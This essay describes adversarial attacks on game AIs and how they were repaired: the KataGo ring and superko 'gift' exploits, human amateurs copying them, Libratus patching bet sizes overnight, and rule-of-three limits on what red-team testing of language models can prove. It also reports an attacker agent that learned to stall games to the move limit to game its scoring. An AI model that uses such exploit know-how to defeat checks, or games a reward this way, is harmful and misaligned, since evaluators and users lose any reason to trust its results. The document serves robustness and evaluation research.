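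KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game like this, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker's result depends almost entirely on that capture. In sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker beat KataGo at 10 million visits by 90 to 168 points, and lost by 128 and 283 points when the attack failed.

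After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was winning by trapping large groups that had few liberties, but most of these groups were not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the attacker relied mostly on trapping rings, and it began to beat deeper searches consistently only near 500 million.

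### Why more search did not fix it

Extra search helped KataGo somewhat. The team took ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made the losing move in games against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

The fully trained attacker partly offset KataGo's deeper search by setting traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average. In the earlier attacker's wins against a shallower search, the gap was 6.4 moves. As with the horizon effect, KataGo's search could miss a loss that was still several moves away. The team gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

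The search formula helps explain this. Its term for trying new moves is proportional to P · √N, where P is the probability the network gives a move and N is the number of visits. If the network gives the right move a hundredth of the usual probability, the search needs 10,000 times as many visits before this term reaches the same size.

Trying the move once may not be enough either, because the network can also misjudge the position that follows. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, Wu wrote that if the network misjudges several moves in a row, even 10 million visits might not be enough to find the right sequence.

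### Losses to amateurs

Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent, won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo itself had overtaken ELF OpenGo after only 513 GPU-days, so the attacker's compute could have trained a very strong ordinary Go program. The small share of compute therefore doesn't prove by itself that the attacker relied on a weakness.

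Its games against people are much better evidence. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The researchers also put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because it chose its moves as if its opponents were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the attacker often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

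No single rating can describe the attacker's results. The team estimated that KataGo's network at 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. The attacker scored 97.3 percent against KataGo, which would normally imply a rating about 620 points higher, or above 5,100, but its results on KGS were those of a beginner.

Some weaker programs also resisted the attacker better than stronger ones did. As the attacker learned to trap large groups, it won less often against the earliest KataGo network in its training. The team's expert thought this network was no better at detecting the traps. When it was far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

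### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu thinks that KataGo's network learned a way of counting liberties that goes wrong when a group forms a loop. He describes it in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. The method would be like starting at one stone and walking along the group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until you reach each end. This gives the right total for a group with ends, but on a ring you never reach one, so you count the same liberties again and again.

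KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, and a count of liberties has to travel along a group one step at a time. Suppose each stone takes the total from the stone on its left, adds that stone's own liberties, and passes the result on. In a line of 20 stones with four liberties, the total stops growing when it reaches the end. In a ring with the same number of stones and liberties, each stone has the correct total of four after 20 steps but a total of eight after 40, which makes a group that is about to die look safe.

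The network handles small rings correctly because stones form one around every single-point eye, so small rings appear constantly in training. Large rings are very rare, and Wu estimates that the simple count works in more than 99.9 percent of positions from ordinary games. When a large ring appears, it often has enough liberties to survive, so the flawed count still gives the right answer. Self-play therefore does little to train the network to use a more difficult method.

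Wu tested the idea by editing positions and checking which player the network predicted would own each point. The serious error appeared when he added a connection that closed a loop, but not when he only surrounded another group. Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons inside the network, using pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone. Breaking the loop strongly changed a few channels in layer 26, and later training on loop positions changed the same channels.

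Another player pressed Wu on how he could know what the network was doing, and Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" The exchange is in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread RobertJasiek started on the same forum.

Later work by the researchers who developed the attack counts against part of the explanation. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can pass information between distant points in a single step. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, yet the original cyclic attack still worked on it, and an attacker with further training beat it consistently. So the weakness does not depend on passing counts from neighbour to neighbour. The rarity of large loops in self-play could still explain it, because that would affect either kind of network.

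### From game records to human wins

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic exploit by studying the attacker's games. He is a strong amateur, well below professional level, and he used no computer help while playing. His method had four steps:

1. Build a small group where the engine will surround it.
2. Leave the engine a good reason to join its surrounding stones into a ring.
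3. Surround the ring from the outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the engine defends.

He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine then played JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

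He also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent almost every time.

Other players had started to copy the attack before the news of Pelrine's wins. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one of them posted a few diagrams and explained that you only had to surround KataGo's ring from inside and outside. Others asked how to make KataGo build the ring. One player got KataGo to give up a large group but still lost the game because they had neglected the rest of the board. A later post began "I did it!" and included the record of a win.

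The bot in that game used only 50 playouts a move (roughly the same as visits), so it may not have been superhuman. But according to RobertJasiek's thread, a player who succeeded at about that time, apparently the same one, was ranked 5 kyu. A 5 kyu is an ordinary club player, with no realistic chance against such a bot in a normal game.

Other engines shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but the program was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

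Pelrine could adapt as he played, and he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, a weaker setting than the attacking program had faced. Other people have used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. An attacker could therefore develop a method on an open engine and use it against one they can't download.

### Whether a person or a computer found the weakness

Some readers replied that a computer, not a person, had really beaten KataGo. Pelrine had learned his method from a program trained on about a million games, using thousands of GPU-days. People had used KataGo heavily for three years to practise and to analyse their own games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

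The reply doesn't convincingly describe Pelrine's games. Kramnik also used a computer to prepare for Deep Fritz, and nobody gives the computer credit for his wins. Pelrine had learned a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves, and he had to apply it to new positions and, with Leela Zero, to a different engine.

The reply is stronger as a point about discovery, although people had already found part of the answer. Wu recalls in RobertJasiek's thread that people first noticed the problem with loops in about 2020 or 2021. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and all of them misjudged the same positions. So at least one expert knew about this blind spot a year or more before the attack, but nobody had a reliable way to reach such a position from an empty board and win from it.

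Players would have found the cyclic exploit hard to learn by trial and error. ArnieChipmunk could improve one move at a time against Leela because each game showed whether the last change had helped. A player who got the cyclic exploit only half right would give away most of the board, fail to capture the ring and lose by 200 points, with no sign that the plan had almost worked. Most KataGo users also had no reason to try it, since they wanted good advice or a good game.

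The attacker could keep playing after a very large number of such losses. It trained on about a million games, roughly 140 times as many as the public played competitively against OpenAI Five in the Arena. But a search of this size has to succeed only once. After that, Pelrine needed only the game records, and later players could learn from his games or from a video.

People might eventually have found the exploit themselves. A group of strong players who started from Wu's observation and tried to force rings might have done it in weeks. Three years without a known exploit was weak evidence that KataGo had no serious weakness, because hardly anyone had been looking in the right way.

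### An AlphaZero replica

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, developed a similar attack on a private replica of AlphaZero at about the same time, in *Approximate exploitability* (2022). Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90 percent of its games when AlphaZero did not search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Like Wang and colleagues' attacker, it predicted its opponent's moves with the opponent's own network and trained against gradually deeper searches, but it did not start by training against older, weaker networks. Timbers and colleagues also did not patch the first weakness they found and search again.

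It is unclear whether AlphaZero was superhuman at 800 visits, because this version had never played a person or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs. Depending on where they started, their estimates ranged from among the top 300 human players to slightly above the best human player.

Gleave and colleagues consider the two teams' exploits distinct and take this as strong evidence that AlphaZero-style programs are inherently vulnerable. The results make it unlikely that KataGo was just one badly trained program, but they cover only one game and one family of training methods. Outsiders also could not examine the AlphaZero replica the way they could examine KataGo.

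### Fighting games

Trained exploiters have also beaten agents in fighting games. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests agents for Street Fighter II, with results that first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024). Ding trained agents with five methods for two-player games, including a league with exploiters like AlphaStar's, and compared them with an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Ding then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new program to beat it.

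The exploiters won between 88 and 100 percent of their games. The league produced the highest-rated agent on the left side of the screen, with an Elo rating of 1682, compared with 1082 for the best agent from simple independent training. With a 600-point gap, the higher-rated player would normally have an expected score of 97 percent. But exploiters beat the league's agent 94 percent of the time and the independently trained agent 96 percent of the time, so the higher rating gave almost no protection against them.

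*FootsiesGym* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a simpler fighting game. An agent called EMAgnet came out ahead of two rivals in direct matches, but exploiters beat it more consistently than they beat any other agent in the study.

People could beat Ding's agents too. The agents defended sensibly when a person attacked, but they lost "rather consistently" to simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks. Ding doesn't say how many games were played. The agents were much weaker than KataGo, and the game's built-in opponent could defeat most of them, so their losses to simple tactics are less surprising. The players apparently found these tactics without a trained exploiter to learn from.

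## How fast engines were repaired and whether repairs held

Once someone publishes an exploit, the developer can try to change the engine so that the exploit no longer works. AWAKE's developer could not do this before the match with Akutsu, because the rules no longer allowed changes to the program. Most developers were free to try, and some had a patch running within days.

To judge a repair, we need to separate three times:

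- The repair delay runs from the discovery of a fault to the first patch.
- The time to measured resistance runs from the patch to a test in which the known exploit mostly fails.
- The time to the next attack runs from the patch to someone's next success against the patched program.

The time until the next attack is the hardest measure to interpret, because it depends on whether anyone is still attacking. If everyone has stopped trying, a patch that changed very little looks as good as one that worked.

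### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, patched itself every night during a 20-day match in January 2017. Four professionals played 120,000 hands against it of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Most of the $200,000 prize money depended on how far each professional finished ahead of the one in last place, which gave them a reason to hide what they learned from each other. By the usual account, they still met each evening to share what they had learned about the program.

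*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) explains why unusual bet sizes could cause trouble for Libratus. The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to work out a reply for each. Libratus instead solved a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes and used the solution as its basic strategy, or "blueprint". If an opponent bet another amount, the program could treat it as the nearest one in the set. Treating $101 as $100 makes almost no difference, but the best reply to $150 may be quite different from the best reply to $100 or $200. An opponent who found a bet size that Libratus handled badly could keep using it.

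In the last two of the four betting rounds, Libratus avoided this problem by calculating a new reply to the exact bet while the hand was in progress. In a small test version of poker, this method cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). In the first two rounds Libratus usually followed the blueprint and rounded. The nightly repairs dealt with the first round:

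1. At the end of each day, Libratus counted the bet sizes that the four opponents together had used most.
2. It chose several of them, favouring common sizes that were far from any size in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, it calculated a strategy for play after each of those bets.
4. In the morning, it added the strategies whose calculations had settled down well enough.

Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide where its own strategy needed more work, not to exploit their mistakes. Sandholm's reason, according to Carnegie Mellon University, was that a program that exploits mistakes leaves itself open if the opponent changes strategy. Most of the new replies were therefore meant to be sound against anyone. For a few bet sizes, Libratus calculated replies in a riskier way, and it used those replies only if opponents chose that size most of the time.

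Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of its four opponents. If the hands were independent and played under the same conditions, luck would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. Both sides changed their play from day to day, so this estimate of the role of luck is only approximate.

Libratus took about a day to repair its play against a chosen bet size. We don't know how much the repairs contributed to its win, because Brown and Sandholm don't report a match played without repairs. They also don't say how much better Libratus did against each repaired size, or how quickly the professionals found another size to exploit.

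The professionals were at a disadvantage because they could not use a weakness in Libratus without revealing it. Someone who attacks KataGo can practise on a private copy, and KataGo's developer learns nothing until the attacker publishes the result.

### Hand-made repairs in KataGo

Wu had dealt with several known weaknesses of Go engines before anyone trained a program to attack KataGo. One was that networks often misread ladders, chases in which the fleeing group has one liberty, gains a second with each move, and immediately loses it. The stones run diagonally until they reach the edge or a stone that decides the chase, which may be a dozen lines from where it began. Neither side has much choice of moves, so ordinary code can work out most ladders. KataGo's network receives information about possible ladders in its input.

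Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult sequence of opening moves in a corner. Wu corrected this by adding positions from the sequence to a collection of specially chosen positions from which KataGo starts about 14 percent of its self-play games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues later trained a new Go engine from scratch, without seeding from Wu's collection (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early lead and won. He agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, and lost. Two games are not much evidence, but the new engine seems to have had the same weakness as early KataGo. If so, KataGo's repair came from the added positions rather than from self-play alone.

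The hand-written rule against passing too early, which had already created one new weakness, also caused trouble in later experiments. Tseng and colleagues turned the rule on when they trained new attackers against KataGo at low visits, which made the games longer. One attacker then learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the computer scored the unfinished board. At one point 59 percent of its training games ended this way. The share fell to 22 percent after the researchers began counting these games as losses for the attacker, and reached zero only when they made the penalty greater than for an ordinary loss.

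### Cyclic groups from 2022 to 2024

Wu used seeding again for the cyclic exploit, in which an attacker captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. Beginning in December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attacker's games. Wu later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked dates from June 2022, so the delay between attack and repair was at most about six months. But people had noticed in 2020 or 2021 that engines misjudged loops, and counting from then, the delay was probably more than a year. The problem apparently became urgent only once someone could use it to win games.

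Tseng and colleagues report that the original attacker's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. KataGo was completing about 200 million steps a month, so this probably took around two months. By May 2023 the repair looked successful. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, that month's network beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search.

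The researchers then trained the attacker for another 168 million steps against the new network, and it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but they now formed at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Wang and colleagues reported the result by July 2023, so the time to the next attack was five to seven months. The same thing happened with two later networks.

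| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The one that beat the December network | 4,096 | 3% |
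| May 2024 | New version | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New version | 65,536 | 56% |

The retrained attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 75 percent, but this doesn't show that KataGo got worse. The attackers were trained in different ways and for different lengths of time, and the later KataGo networks had a different design.

The researchers trained the attacker for the December 2023 network over several months, switching to newer versions of KataGo as they came out. The attacker made almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker's games to KataGo's training, and by May the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent.

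The team then trained another attacker, which made a larger, oblong ring. They started from the version that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for 293 more GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the attacker that beat the December network. The new attacker's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

The larger-ring attack also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so KataGo already had this weakness before the February repair. The earlier attacker had used a different attack.

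Pelrine also tried to copy these methods without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits using its own attacker's method. He beat it with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Seeding had removed one exploit but left another that was easier for people to use.

### The gift exploit

Tseng and colleagues found a different kind of exploit by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. After 1,697 more GPU-days of training, the new attacker won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo was already superhuman at 64 visits.

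The exploit depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, gives an example. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo could normally recapture one stone at once, but here that would repeat an earlier position, so the move is illegal. The attacker then takes the key point and brings a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves those rules forbid.

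In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu's best guess was that the network had learned that this shape was safe and had missed a rare exception. The shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. The choice of superko rule almost never changes the right move, and when Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

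The mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves, so extra search helps much more than it does with rings. The attacker's win rate dropped steeply when KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the exploit work when KataGo did almost no search, in a game recorded on *Adversarial policies in Go*, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. At those settings, KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange.

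Wu added gift positions to the training games in February 2024, about two months after the release of the network the exploit had beaten. The gift attacker then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness was probably not a side effect of the work on rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding a tiny share of games might be too weak a repair, so Tseng and colleagues tried a much heavier one. They trained the June 2022 network against the original attacker, then trained the attacker against the updated network, and alternated this way for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

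At 256 visits, each repaired network quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker used in its training. It usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the ninth attacker, which no network had trained against, won 59 percent of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

All nine attackers captured rings. The group inside the ring varied in size, and in two rounds it contained kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth attacker made a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it first. An amateur who knows how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop the rest, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

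The ninth attacker had trained against a long series of practice opponents that an outsider would not have. The researchers therefore trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original and using only the final repaired network as its target. It won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the repaired network.

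*Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how this attacker gets KataGo to build its ring out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect by playing in the other. At the end of the game, the attacker threatens to cut a joint. KataGo protects the joint, but this fills the ring's last liberty, and KataGo loses the whole ring. It could have captured one of several loose stones instead.

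Another attacker began its games by passing several times. It won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. When the attacker passed as Black, KataGo could have won by passing too, because White gets extra points. A setting that makes KataGo cautious about passing kept it from doing so. With the setting off, the attack no longer worked when the attacker played Black.

Nine rounds of repair therefore gave KataGo real protection against separately trained attackers, at least when it searched deeply. But an attacker's failure at 4,096 visits doesn't prove that KataGo was safe. The original attacker learned to beat deep search only late in its training, and the ninth attacker's results show that ways to beat deep search still existed. The repairs also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, lowering its estimated rating at 4,096 visits by 107 Elo points, though it was still far above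 human level.

### A different kind of network

A developer might avoid a fault by replacing the part that seems to cause it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their vision transformer engine, which still lost to cyclic attacks after 563 GPU-days of self-play training.

The original cyclic attacker, with no extra training, won 2.5 percent of its games against the new engine at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, a level at which the researchers estimate the engine was superhuman. In total, including the original attacker's training, the attack used more than four times as much computing as the engine's training.

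The team also built a winning position for Black on an 11-by-11 board. At 512 visits, the engine gave White an 80 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate correctly fell to 2 percent. The engine also evaluated the original position correctly at 2,048 visits.

For comparison, the researchers trained a smaller, ordinary engine in the same way. Both engines became vulnerable to the original attacker early in training, and became more vulnerable as they got stronger. The transformer was stronger when it developed the weakness than the ordinary engine was, so the new design may have helped slightly.

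### The cost of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a fixed attack, one that doesn't change in response to the repair, takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, they spent 282 GPU-days training KataGo and 5,114 training the attackers, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, training KataGo to deal with the current attacker took 8 GPU-days, and training the next attacker took 1,195.

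Wu's seeding probably took even less compute. The researchers estimate that KataGo used about 2,800 GPU-days to train between December 2022 and May 2023. If seeded games took as much compute as others, the 0.08 percent of games that were seeded used a little over two GPU-days. Retraining the attacker to beat the May network took about 1,150 GPU-days.

Tseng and colleagues describe new attacks as needing little computing because they compare the attacker's training with all of KataGo's training, not just with the repair. The attackers that beat the official networks used between 6 and 13 percent as much computing as their targets. A developer who can see an attack will usually need much less computing to repair the weakness than the attacker used, but trying again is still practical for the attacker.

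For this reason, the researchers think a Go engine might become secure if it trained against enough different attacks. Finding the attacks is slow, so they suggest looking for faster methods. They also suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, which is roughly what Libratus did with bet sizes. This would be hard to do for KataGo, because anyone can download a network and attack a copy that never changes.

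### Networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest official one with published results from a newly trained attacker, and the newest figure is the 56 percent at 65,536 visits. A larger, stronger KataGo network came out the same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because their software would have needed extra work.

KataGo's update log has since recorded two strong new networks, in March and April 2026. In August the project began switching its self-play to transformers. By September these were training well, and the developers expected to improve them further. Nobody seems to have published an attack on any of these networks, or a test showing that they resist attacks.

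The earlier transformer experiment suggests that the new design may not have solved the problem. But that engine was trained for only 563 GPU-days and without Wu's seeded positions, so KataGo's transformers may well do better. Their ratings don't show whether they do, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to set up a large ring.

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the training games will always lack some unusual combination of features.

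### Narrow faults and general ones

These cases may show that narrow rules fix narrow faults quickly, but that general faults keep coming back in new forms. The table also includes the Dota bot that lost to a player who bought a magic wand early, and Crafty, whose repairs are identified by version number but mostly undated.

| Fault | Patch | Discovery to patch | Patch to measured resistance | Patch to next attack | Outcome |
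|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota bot, early wand | Items added to training | Less than a week | Not measured | Unknown | Bot learned a way to limit the wand |
| Libratus, rounded bets | Replies calculated overnight | About a day | Not measured separately | Unknown | Libratus won the match |
| Crafty, predictable openings | New rule for choosing moves | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Openings varied more |
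| KataGo, ladders | Extra input to the network | Unknown | Unknown | None known | No longer a reliable way to win |
| KataGo, Flying Dagger | Seeded positions | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Corrected |
| KataGo, passing | Hand-written rule | Unknown | Within the same study | Within the same study | Old attack failed, new weakness appeared |
| KataGo, original ring | Seeded positions | Six months at most | Five months at most | Five to seven months | Returned in a new form |
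| KataGo, December 2023 ring | More seeded positions | Under three months | About three months at most | At least three months | Returned in a new form |
| KataGo, gift | Seeded positions | About two months at most | About three months at most | None known | Old attack failed |

The repair delays don't support the first half of this idea. Every known delay, including those for rings, is six months or less, and the delay is unknown for most of the faults that look narrow.

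The outcomes fit the idea better, but the tests were not equally hard. The gift repair has worked against the old gift attacker, but nobody has published a gift attacker retrained against a repaired network. The first ring repair also worked against the old ring attacker, then failed when the researchers retrained that attacker. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network was trained from a ring attacker, so it was unlikely to try the gift attack.

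There is still a good reason to expect the gift repair to last longer. The exploit needs one small shape and a particular order of moves, and its effect appears within three moves. Rings can differ in many more ways. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of them:

- The ring may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and the eye may or may not be of a special type that only loops can have.
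- Its connections may be loose or solid.
- The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled.
- The ring may be racing another group for liberties, making eyes, or both.
- The position may or may not involve kos, liberties that take extra moves to fill, or a second ring inside the first.

Multiplying these possibilities gives 864 combinations, not counting differences in the size of the ring or the number of liberties. Some can't occur, and many may need no separate repair. But if each one needed its own attacker, and each attacker took the average compute of the nine rounds, finding them all would take about 490,000 GPU-days, nearly 12 times as many as KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

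Libratus's opponents also had thousands of bet sizes to choose from, so the number of possible variations doesn't fully explain why some faults return after a repair. Bet sizes lie along a single line, so a repair for one size also helps with nearby sizes. If the blueprint covers $100 and $200, a bet between them can be up to $50 from the nearest covered size. Adding a reply to $150 reduces that distance to at most $25, which helps with bets of $130 and $170 too. KataGo's training on one kind of ring gave much less protection against similar rings. A general fault seems most likely to return when a repair for one case does little for similar cases.

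A narrow rule can also fail by affecting moves unrelated to the fault, as the rule against early passing did when KataGo needed to pass.

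## The statistics of exploits missed before release

A serious fault can survive a great deal of testing. People used KataGo heavily for about three years before anyone published an exploit. This is partly because a determined opponent plays games unlike the test games, and a clean test record puts an upper bound on how often an engine is likely to fail only in games similar to those tested.

### How much a clean record rules out

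Suppose an engine loses whenever a certain kind of position, the trigger, comes up. If the trigger appears in a fraction f of ordinary games, and the games are independent, then N games all miss it with probability

(1 − f)^N

With f = 0.001, a developer who tests the engine in N = 1,000 games has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the fault.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to language models, where a test is usually one prompt from a fixed set. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes every test. The largest of the eight sets Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts.

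| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testers don't know the true rate, but they can work out which rates would make a clean record surprising. If we count anything with a probability below 5 percent as surprising, the borderline rate satisfies

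(1 − f)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 games without a failure, we can put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of games. The limit falls slowly as testing continues. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

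The probability that the failure rate is below the limit also depends on what we believed before the test, so it need not be 95 percent. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate half as high. If we start out thinking the two equally likely, 520 clean tests lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent. When the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same tests lower the probability of the higher rate to about 7 percent. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against rare faults than against common ones.

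Both formulas assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, which raises the limit from about 0.6 percent to about 2 percent. By this reckoning, an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has carried out one trial.

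### When the opponent looks for the trigger

The rule of three also assumes that later opponents play like the testers. Suppose a player reaches the trigger in a fraction a of games, and the engine then loses with probability q. The engine loses a fraction a · q of its games against that player through the trigger. Ordinary testing puts an upper bound on a · q only for players who reach the trigger by accident.

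Suppose ordinary players trigger a weakness in 0.1 percent of games, and the engine loses 95 percent of the games in which that happens. The engine then loses fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games this way. An attacker who can trigger the weakness in 98 percent of games beats the same engine in about 93 percent of all games, with the same 95 percent loss rate once the weakness is triggered.

The rings in Go are similar to this example. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, yet the program that built them on purpose beat KataGo in 97 percent of games.

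Testing more games of the same kind can still miss an exploit. After a million games without a failure, the failure rate in ordinary play is probably below three in a million. But if ordinary players reach the trigger only once in a million games, the engine could still fail every time someone reaches it. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption connecting the tests to later use, a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

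Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attackers' prompts.

A skilled search can provide much more evidence than random tests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. A tester would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to learn as much about a fault with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to try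 their methods on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report how often the methods succeed in such a check.

### The first loss in the Dota Arena

We can use the miss formula to ask whether players improved during the Dota Arena. OpenAI Five lost 0.58 percent of its competitive games there, and its first loss came in game 459. If every game had carried the same risk, the chance of getting through the first 458 without a loss would be

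(1 − 0.0058)^458 ≈ 0.07

On average, the first loss would have come at about game 173. Leaving out the abandoned games raises the loss rate to 1.02 percent, but if people abandoned games at a steady rate, only about 260 finished games would have come before the first loss, so the probability is still 7 percent.

This is weak evidence that players did worse at the start. If they had begun at half the overall success rate, the probability of a first win that late would have been 27 percent, about four times what it was at the overall rate. Five was frozen, so any change had to come from the human side, though not necessarily from people learning.

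Better teams may have arrived later. ONE Esports identifies the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes and may have been good enough to do so without anyone else's advice. Teams also had little time to practise, since only about eight games of that length fit into the six hours before the first win. GamesBeat reports a peak of 688 simultaneous games, so the teams could not all have learned from each other's results.

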